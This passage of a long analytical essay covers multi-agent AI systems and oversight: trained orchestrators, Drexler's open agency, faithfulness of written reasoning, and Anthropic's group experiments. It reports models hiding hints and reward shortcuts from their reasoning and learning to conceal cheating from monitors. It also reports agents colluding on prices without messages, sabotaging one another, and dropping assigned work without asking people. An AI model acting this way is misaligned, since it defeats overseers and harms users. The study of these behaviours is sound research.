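The most impressive recent evidence for absorption comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. According to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

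A month earlier, OpenAI had used a very different method on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to Park's *OpenAI’s 10,000-Agent Navier-Stokes Claim Solves the Wrong Problem*, and cost millions of dollars in computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links the model behind the October results to this earlier work, so the same model seems to have produced hundreds of results without a large team of agents.

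It is less clear how the model ran, because a single prompt can start many processes. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt for an earlier OpenAI proof included an instruction to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. "A single AI agent" is a more specific description, but outsiders can check it for very few of the results, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten.

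Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, and conclude that it rules out another swarm of 10,000 agents. A small team remains possible, because 20 million tokens would give 64 agents more than 300,000 each. An hour of "Pro" computing may also include parallel runs, since OpenAI's earlier o3-pro ran several instances on the same question, according to Epoch AI.

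If OpenAI's description is right, the results are strong evidence that a current model can do research-level mathematics without an external team. They are much weaker evidence that it does so through an internal society, because they show almost nothing about how the model is organised internally. The model produced publishable results on about 9 percent of the problems, and nobody has reported whether a team of 10,000 agents would have solved many of the others.

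### Training the orchestrator

In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that training could also make models better at working in teams. Its example of a hand-built team was Anthropic's Claude Research, whose engineers wrote separate roles for searching and for citing sources, and rules for how many agents to start. The team of agents did 90 percent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

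Epoch AI expected training to replace such rules, because engineers cannot anticipate every task and an agent that has seen the task can choose a better division of work. It also expected teams to remain useful because they save time and give each agent a short, uncluttered context. This view applies Sutton's lesson to the rules of cooperation, so the model learns when to create a team. The prediction covered only the following year or two, and Epoch AI acknowledged that a future kind of model might do parallel work internally.

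Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, was a clear step in this direction. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, calls it the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator. The orchestrator can create up to 100 agents, known as subagents, which together take up to 1,500 steps. Training works like this:

1. The orchestrator receives a task, together with tools for creating subagents and giving them work.
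2. The subagents, which run on a fixed earlier version of the model, carry out their parts and return the results.
3. The orchestrator completes the task and receives a reward.
4. Training adjusts the orchestrator's parameters and leaves the subagents' unchanged.

Freezing the subagents simplifies credit assignment. A team can succeed even if one subagent made a mistake, or fail even if most of them did well. If only the orchestrator is trained, the only decisions that need credit or blame are how it divided the work and used the results.

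The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards creating subagents, because the orchestrator otherwise tends to do everything alone. This can encourage it to start many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

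Moonshot also limited the number of **critical steps**, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

with one term for each stage of the task. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step creating ten subagents. If each takes 12 steps, the stage counts as 13 critical steps, although the agents took 121 in total. If one subagent takes 30 steps and the other nine take 10 each, the total is still 121 but the stage counts as 31. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to divide work evenly.

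This is close to a test of Papert's principle, the idea that a mind advances by finding better ways to manage skills it already has. The subagents' skills stayed fixed while the orchestrator learned, and accuracy on the training tasks rose steadily. The table compares the finished system with the same model working alone.

| Test | Single agent | Trained team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
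| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. But on BrowseComp, a single agent scored 74.9 percent when the harness discarded its history each time the context grew too long. This simple measure achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain and left the team 3.5 points ahead.

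Even that lead doesn't come from an equal-budget comparison, because limiting critical steps restricts time, not total computation. The published scores also compare the team with single agents rather than with an untrained orchestrator given good written instructions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training the orchestrator. The survey adds that Moonshot disclosed too little about its data and experiments for others to reproduce them.

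A separate test suggests that the training did more to encourage parallel work than to improve it. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents different orchestrators ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Trained orchestration and absorption are compatible, because training can put the skill of managing a team into one model's parameters while the work is still spread over many runs. A model that learned both to reason alone and to manage a team could choose between the two for each task.

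### Reading a society with one member

In a team of agents, the harness delivers the messages, so it can log them, hold one back, or stop a single agent while the others continue. Freezing the subagents, as Moonshot did, probably also helps keep the messages readable, since an orchestrator can hardly develop a private code with subagents whose weights don't change. The next section discusses whether readable messages can be trusted.

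An overseer of a single model can inspect only its written reasoning or its activations, because there are no messages between agents to intercept. Activations are the numbers that pass between the network's layers.

A single model's written reasoning has the advantage of being in one place, whereas agents in a team may communicate through a channel that nobody is monitoring. But the reward in Kim and colleagues' experiment depended on the answer and the format, so it did not encourage the model to write down everything that influenced its answer, including any objections it considered. Outsiders may not even see the written reasoning. For OpenAI's manuscripts, the public has summaries for ten results rather than the full text.

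Activations can reveal what the text omits, and they allow a kind of control that a message log does not. When Kim and colleagues weakened the surprise feature, the model's output contained less self-questioning, so a developer could in principle monitor such a feature to detect a drop in self-checking. Monitoring or adjusting features requires knowing what they mean and having access to the model's parameters, which the makers of most leading models do not give to outsiders. In the study, other language models wrote the feature descriptions and classified nearly half of the 32,768 features as related to some kind of expertise, a category too broad to help an overseer much in understanding what the model is doing.

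## Comprehensive AI Services: a proposal to keep the parts separate

A society inside one model is hard to inspect. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology and a former doctoral student of Minsky's, has proposed dividing large jobs among separate systems so that more of the work passes between them in a form people can inspect.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that general machine intelligence could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service does a limited task for a client, and together the services can do anything a general agent could. In a talk that EA Global published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that he avoids the term AGI because people who use it usually mean an agent.

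### A service that makes services

Drexler's standard example of a service is translation. A very good translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and law, but it only takes in one text and returns another, and it doesn't need to plan for what happens afterwards. Training that rewards quality and efficiency would also tend to remove any computation spent on other things, so Drexler thinks such components would have none to spare for planning world domination.

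A fixed list of services would always lack some skill, so the services have to include the development of new ones. Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan. One service asks the doctors what they need, another proposes designs, a third trains the software and a fourth tests it on unfamiliar scans. Once these services have finished, the hospital receives a fixed version that cannot modify itself and stays the same until the developers release another.

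Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI can automate or speed up any human task.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. AI can therefore automate or speed up all of AI research.

This can happen without any single system rewriting itself. As a small example, AlphaEvolve improved one program used to train a later Gemini model, but it did not change the models that proposed the improvements.

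Systems can also learn from experience without each one changing while in use. If a thousand self-driving cars send their data to one developer, the developer gathers experience a thousand times as fast as a single car would. It can then train an update, test it and send it to every car. An overseer who tests the released version knows what all the cars are running, which would not be true if each car learned on its own.

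Long-term goals remain with the people and institutions that use the services. A hospital may want to reduce deaths from cancer over the next 20 years, but no service needs a goal that lasts longer than its own task.

### Building a vaccine factory

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler adapted the idea to language models. "Agency" here means an organisation, like a government agency, and not Minsky's group of mental agents. Drexler recommends the scheme for large jobs that require several skills over a long period, such as building a factory. Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine factory within three years for at most $200 million. The work might go like this:

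1. **Propose.** The ministry gives the goal, budget and deadline to several models, which write a dozen different plans.
2. **Criticise.** Other models look for faults. One checks the costs, another checks the sites for flood risk, and a third looks for anything the plans leave out.
3. **Choose.** Officials read the best three plans, with the critics' objections, and pick one.
4. **Act.** Separate agents carry out limited steps. One requests prices for equipment, with no power to buy any, and another drafts the building permit. Each has a deadline and stops when it has finished.
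5. **Report.** Monitoring systems compare the agents' reports with outside records, such as the ministry's bank account. If a soil survey finds that the ground is too soft, the officials ask for revised plans before anyone starts building.

A planning model with a hidden bias toward one equipment supplier would have difficulty steering the purchase to that supplier. Its plan would have to pass the critics and the officials, and then the agent requesting prices might find a cheaper supplier. In a single agent, the same bias could affect the plan, the purchase and the report.

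The fixed roles give an overseer specific places to look, and the limited tasks restrict how much damage one mistake can do before the next check. Having several critics helps most when their errors are independent. If each of three critics independently misses a hidden fault 20 percent of the time, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If they always miss the same faults, three critics are no better than one. Adding critics also produces more false alarms. If each of the three independently objects to 10 percent of sound plans, about 27 percent of sound plans will draw at least one mistaken objection, which the officials will have to recognise as mistaken.

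Critics could also collude with the planners. Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile if there are many participants with different training and goals, since one honest critic can expose the rest. He also proposes that the models start each problem with no memory of earlier ones, so that they cannot build up trust or return favours. The next section describes Anthropic's group experiments, which show how agents behave when they interact.

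Forgetting has a drawback, since a shared workspace made the ScaleMAS agents more accurate and the Fermat teams could hardly have worked without one. Drexler's scheme can keep a project record that people can read while wiping each model's own memory between tasks. But a long project needs a detailed record, and a more detailed record has more room for messages that an overseer might miss.

### Why tools tend to become agents

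An older proposal went further by limiting AI to giving advice. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, rather than as an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools would lose the competition with agents. If a person's approval takes up a fraction h of the time a job requires, then speeding up everything else can make the job at most

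1 / h

times faster. When approval takes half the time, the limit is a factor of two, however fast the software becomes. People may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where human players used chess programs, people at first improved on the programs by choosing among their suggested moves. From around 2007, more and more games turned on human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

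Gwern also argues that being able to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run next. An agent can also decline to act when acting would not help, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. The argument holds only if the agent has learned when to do nothing, and it concerns performance, not safety. Claude Mythos Preview's higher score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools fits Gwern's claim but does not prove it. However, language models got much of their knowledge from predicting text that people had written, without taking any actions.

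*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool may itself recommend the change. If someone asks for the most efficient plan and the AI is their most capable resource, the best plan may be to let the AI run the project. A planning model in the factory example could honestly propose this because it would save the ministry money.

These arguments damage Karnofsky's proposal more than Drexler's, because his open agency already includes agents that act. Its third step, where people choose, is most at risk from competition. Drexler replies that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Officials could spend a week choosing a factory site without delaying a three-year project much.

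That is convincing for a few large decisions. Most projects also involve thousands of small ones, and someone has to decide which are important enough for a person to see. Anthropic's second Fermat team worked without the researcher who had occasionally set priorities for the first. This was fairly safe because the kernel checked the proof, but a company could be tempted to remove people from projects that have no such check. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says AI companies are already building agents because customers want them and they make business sense.

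### Can the work be divided?

Richard Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo's example of work that is hard to divide among services was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes the essay. The textbook formalisation project had a similar problem when two agents defined the same operation in conflicting ways.

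Whether dividing work helps depends on the task. In the 260-configuration experiment, teams did much better than single agents on financial analysis but much worse on crafting in *Minecraft*. Building a factory partly resembles both tasks. Separate agents can study the sites, the permits and the equipment, as in financial analysis, but some steps depend on earlier ones, as in crafting, because nobody can lay the foundations before choosing a site.

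Ngo also expected that systems whose parts and connections were designed by hand would be less competitive than systems that learned them. Language models have made this less of a problem than it looked in 2019. They all read English, so engineers do not have to invent a new format for every pair of services, and people can read what passes between them. But the parts may still need to exchange information that is hard to put into words.

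Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo suspected that a service able to do this for any task would need to understand the world broadly and follow long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would want to divide this service into limited parts too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

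Kimi K2.5's orchestrator is a modest version of the service Ngo described. It works on one task at a time, so nothing in its training would obviously give it long-term goals. An orchestrator trained to run a company for years would be closer to what Ngo feared. In the factory example, officials do much of the coordination themselves, which is safer but takes up their time.

### Goals that belong to no part

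A collection of services could behave as if it had a goal even though none of its members did. Suppose a company tests two equally accurate versions of an advice service, but one tends to recommend plans that require more advice later. If the company keeps the version customers use more, it will keep that one. After many rounds, customers may find the service very hard to give up, although neither the company nor any of its models had the goal of making them dependent.

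Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. He expects a system of services to protect itself, acquire resources and improve its technology in this sense, much as the world economy does. But he thinks attributing a will to it would be a mistake, because an economy does not make secret plans to defeat people who try to regulate it.

The distinction is fair, but a tropism can do harm without a plan. It can also be harder to detect than a plan, because each transcript of the advice service might contain only sensible advice. A supervisor like Minsky's B-brain would find no confusion to correct. To detect the tropism, an overseer would have to compare the two versions' effects on customers over months, and would need a reason to do so.

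Drexler acknowledges that such risks would remain under his proposal. He writes that services could be addictive, help criminals, or make it easier to build dangerous general agents, and he calls for more research on agent-like behaviour that emerges from interactions between services. Rules for whole networks, which the section on the patchwork hypothesis covers, are partly meant to address such behaviour.

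### Goals written in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that a single agent can be fairly safe if it keeps its goals where people can read them. They define a language agent as a language model with one or more files that store its goals, beliefs, observations and plans as sentences. The surrounding software gives the model the relevant sentences, and the model writes a plan based on them.

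Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One of its residents, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running for local office and spent it asking other residents for their votes. The software recorded what happened to him, and a language model rated how important each memory was. Anyone could look up his goal and his plan to see why he was talking to his neighbours.

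Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with earlier agents, which learned their goals from numerical rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down. In another, an agent that had to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys it did not need. Researchers can simply tell a language agent to stack the bricks or open the chests, and its model has enough common sense to understand the instruction.

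To estimate how much this reduces the risk of losing control of AGI, they start from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each is conditional on AGI existing and on the statements above it in the table being true.

| Statement | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build | 40% | 20% | 4% |
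| Some systems meet situations that make them seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The larger reduction makes the risk 200 times smaller, because it divides two of the probabilities by ten and a third by two. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer these numbers only as illustrations. Even so, 0.05 percent is much too confident, since all three reductions depend on the agent's written goals and plans being the ones that determine what it does. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this is wrong, and that the risk would then be Carlsmith's original 10 percent. The overall risk is

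0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%

or about 20 times the lower estimate. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the written goals are misleading.

They considered a model with hidden goals of its own, and replied that the model does not know its answers control an agent and can pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in files that people can read. The first point is no longer true of most agents, because developers now train models to act through tools, and the harness gives them a list of those tools. The second point still has some merit, but a model that has the same hidden preference in every call can act on it without writing it down.

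Developers have also returned to training by reward. They reward reasoning models for correct answers, so a model may learn to cheat on tests without any sign of this in its goal file. The file could contain only "fix the bug" even if training had taught the model to make the tests pass by any means, much as the robot learned to turn over the brick.

In the journal version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest letting an agent act only if, for example, ten instances of its model recommend the same plan. This extra safeguard would stop many random mistakes, but it would do little about a tendency that all ten instances learned in the same training.

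The critic Yum raised a different objection, that AI which reliably follows its user's goals is also more useful to malicious users. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original argument concerned only the risk of people losing control of AI, not deliberate misuse. That is a fair reply, but it means the table leaves out misuse, which is one of the main dangers.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

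In 2023 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of one worrying result, from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who had shown that a suggestion in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that the models could then explain their answers without mentioning it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4, saw no such errors, and doubted the problem would persist in newer models.

Reasoning models still often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a shortcut that earned the reward without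 solving the problem. The models learned to use the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in under 2 percent of cases.

Written reasoning can still be very useful to an overseer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, which often stated its plan to cheat. But when they also penalised the stronger model for such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Developers who want honest records should therefore be very careful about training a model on its monitor's reports.

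The hints in Chen's experiment were also easy to use without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model has more trouble hiding its reasoning when a task is too hard to do without written steps. In their tests, models generally needed detailed instructions or further training to evade a monitor on such tasks. Later that year, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that most leading models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

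The 2026 experiment that strengthened a "surprise" feature in a small reasoning model is another reason for caution, because much of the improvement may have come from computation that the text did not describe.

An open agency depends less on written reasoning than a single agent does. If a plan tells an agent to request prices from three named companies, the agent will do so whether or not the planner gave its real reason for choosing them. The written plan is therefore a good guide to what the system will do next, but a much poorer guide to why the planner proposed it. An official who sees the three names can ask an independent critic to find a fourth company without knowing why the planner chose the first three. Drexler also notes that critics can reject a poorly explained plan.

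### General models in narrow jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide the services. Instead, one language model can translate, write code, answer medical questions and plan a factory. He also conceded that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that companies will probably build them. The success of general models weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated, though he did not think it refuted the argument.

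He replies that a general model can still have a narrow job. The open agency assigns roles, and the same highly capable model could fill any or all of them. Developers can also adapt a model to a task with further training or instructions, so its general ability makes specialisation easier.

This keeps the organisation chart but gives up one of the original safeguards. A translation system from 2019 could not have run a company even if asked. A language model that works as a translator today might be able to, and only its instructions, training and the limits of its harness keep it to translation. In the factory example, the agent that requests prices might be able to rewrite the whole plan, so the ministry has to deny it access to the plan's files and the bank account. Such barriers can fail, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

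Using one model for several roles also makes correlated errors more likely. Drexler suggests varying the models through training and prompts, which may help, but even mixing model families brought only a small gain in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments. A ministry that could afford only one extra check might do better to hire an engineer to visit the site than to pay for another critic built on the same model.

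## Anthropic's group experiments: how teams of agents fail

Drexler's open agency needs agents that divide work sensibly, share what they find and criticise each other without colluding. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on whether groups of Claude models can do this. In most of the experiments, the agents had no orchestrator and had to coordinate as equals.

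### Finding flaws in software

The most successful team had 45 agents, all with the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum and review the others' findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

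| | Team | Independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The team found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. The team could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the team's flaws lay outside them. Within the core directories, the team found about 133 flaws, or five per million tokens, though that token count includes some used to search elsewhere. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The team still looks somewhat better, but the independent agents found only 21 flaws, too few to support a strong conclusion about the difference.

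Much of the team's advantage therefore came from choosing where to look. The independent agents couldn't choose because Anthropic had assigned their search areas, not because they couldn't talk to each other. A fairer comparison would give independent agents 27 million tokens and let them search anywhere, though without a forum they might all pick the same places.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But the overlap is small mainly because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, nine of which the team had missed. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If the team finds 12 of every 21 flaws in the core directories, its 133 imply about 230 in all (133 × 21/12), and more if both methods tend to find the easy ones.

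The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such coordination to overtake independent searching. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson adds that coordination probably matters more in a real attack than in this test. A lone agent can find a flaw in one piece of code, but attackers often need to combine several flaws, and many agents can act before the defenders respond.

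### Eighty agents write a game

An agent that missed a flaw did not hinder the other agents' searches. Writing a program together is harder, because each part has to work with the others. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents a forum and a shared code repository, and asked them to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours.

All the games were bad. They ran at speeds people couldn't follow, their interfaces made little sense, and they were very hard to learn. The smallest team had ten agents, so the experiment can't show whether one agent would have done better.

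The models differed in how their agents handled each other's code. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (requests to merge a change into the main version) and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents rarely edited each other's files.

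Anthropic measured this with a score for code sharing. If an agent wrote a share p of each file it worked on, its score is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

with one term per file. An agent that wrote all of one file and 20 percent of another scores 0.13, while one that wrote 20 percent of each scores 0.8. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high score with a high rate of merging.

A low score is not necessarily a fault, since human programmers also try to divide a program into parts with clear owners. Sonnet 5's cooperation did not lead to a good game. Merging and sharing measure how smoothly a team works, not whether anyone would want to play the game.

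Some game teams had prescribed roles, such as artistic direction or play testing, and some had one agent as chief executive, but neither arrangement made much difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, argues that the chief executive had the title but no power to cancel work or control a budget. This may partly explain the result, but the lead of the second Fermat team also got its authority from instructions. Unlike the Fermat agents, the game teams had no program to reject bad work, and a program could hardly have judged whether their game was fun.

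### Thirty agents with one idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told a group to make something impressive, more than half of its members built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have talked to each other.

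Agents that run on the same model differ only in their contexts and harnesses. When these are also similar, the agents tend to make the same choice, even if thousands of others are possible. This similarity also produces the correlated errors that limit the benefit of having agents vote, but here it affects their actions as well as their answers.

Identical behaviour does more harm when agents compete for something scarce than when they give two branches the same name. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

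A single agent would have lost little by asking so often, but trouble arose because all the agents used the same strategy. Computer networks handle a similar problem by having each machine wait a random time before retrying, so that identical machines behave differently. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but thinks the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

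Letting agents send each other messages did not always help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, or defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects. Agents that could send messages in this game settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people in the same situation would.

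### Fixing prices without a word

Between three and eight agents sold the same product in a simulated market. Each had the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. In theory, the cheapest seller in such a market gets all the customers, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price falls to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

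Sellers can keep prices high without a secret code. Suppose four sellers have costs of $10 per sale and share 100 customers equally at a price of $15, so each earns $125 a round. If one cuts its price to $14.99, it takes every customer and earns $499 that round. If the others respond by selling at cost, it then earns nothing. After four rounds it has $499, compared with the $500 it would have earned by staying at $15, and it falls further behind every round after that. A seller that expects many rounds and a quick response can work this out alone.

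Equal prices do not prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition would also charge the same price, about $10. Anthropic does not report how far above cost the silent agents' prices were, so this result is weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreement. Silent collusion would be more troubling for oversight, however, because agents that only follow each other's public prices leave no messages for an overseer to read, unlike the agents that made the explicit agreement. A regulator would have to compare prices with costs.

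### Facts that only one agent has

A team should have an advantage when its members have different information, but only if they share it. Psychologists test this in people with **hidden profile** tasks, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, while facts scattered among the members show which option is right.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies. East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, though there is also a driveway. All four agents have these facts, and each has one more:

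| Agent | Extra fact |
| --- | --- |
| A | The river is just below the bridge. |
| B | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| C | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| D | A huge fire is blocking the supply truck. |

Based on the facts all the agents share, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But A's and B's facts together mean that the bridge will probably flood, and C's and D's suggest that the tunnel is impassable, which leaves North Hill. No single extra fact settles the choice, so each agent has little reason to mention its own, and nobody has told the agents that their information differs. If A opens by proposing East Town and the others see nothing wrong with it, the discussion can end before anyone mentions the dam.

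Anthropic ran tasks of this type with 400 groups of four agents for each model. Each group discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coin toss would be right half the time, so for most models, the evidence all the agents shared misled the groups into doing worse than chance.

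Li and colleagues looked for the cause using 65 such tasks and 15 older models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. On average, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. The researchers then made each agent reveal everything it had in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4 to 93 percent. The agents could combine the facts once they had seen them, so the groups had failed mostly because their members didn't share what they knew.

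Making agents follow a short discussion procedure helped much more than telling them to share everything. On three tasks with GPT-4.1, the instruction to share raised accuracy from 23 to 47 percent. In the procedure, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two important facts and one reason the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 groups reached 80 percent accuracy on the 18 tasks without being told that their members had different information.

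Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience*, a 2026 paper on communication between agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis finding that they spend more of their discussion on facts all members know than on facts only one member knows. On Li and colleagues' three test tasks, GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from the full evidence but worse at getting it from other group members. With all the facts from the start, the model was right 73 percent of the time and people were right 60 percent. After discussion, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23 percent of the time and human groups were right 39 percent.

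### When to trust a lone voice

Encouraging agents to trust a colleague with unusual information would help in these tasks, but it could make them easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this danger with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripted programs rather than agents. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the honest ones.

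As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible policy.

The listener had to give less weight to a source that disagreed with the others, whereas a group with hidden facts has to give more weight to a member that disagrees. A general instruction to be sceptical, or to be open-minded, would therefore improve one result and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests that a model can learn to tell the two situations apart. Anthropic points out that people also have help from outside their own judgement, such as reputations and courts, which agents mostly lack. The next section covers proposals to build such institutions for agents.

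### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none was told about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. The copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

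With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models finished within two hours.

Anthropic counted some Mythos runs as truces even though one agent had first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

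A truce could also fail the people who had assigned the work. In the best truces, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, the agents held a contest between versions in the three languages. The agent working in Rust proposed performance measures that looked neutral but that it expected Rust to win. The losing agents conceded politely and abandoned their instructions, so two of the three assignments were dropped without anyone asking the people who gave them. An overseer who checked only whether the conflict had ended would have missed this.

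### One agent for everyone, or one each

Conflicts between agents do not have to be so stark. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied ordinary requests that compete for a shared resource, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They compared a coordinator, one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could send messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings:

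- **Computing budget:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
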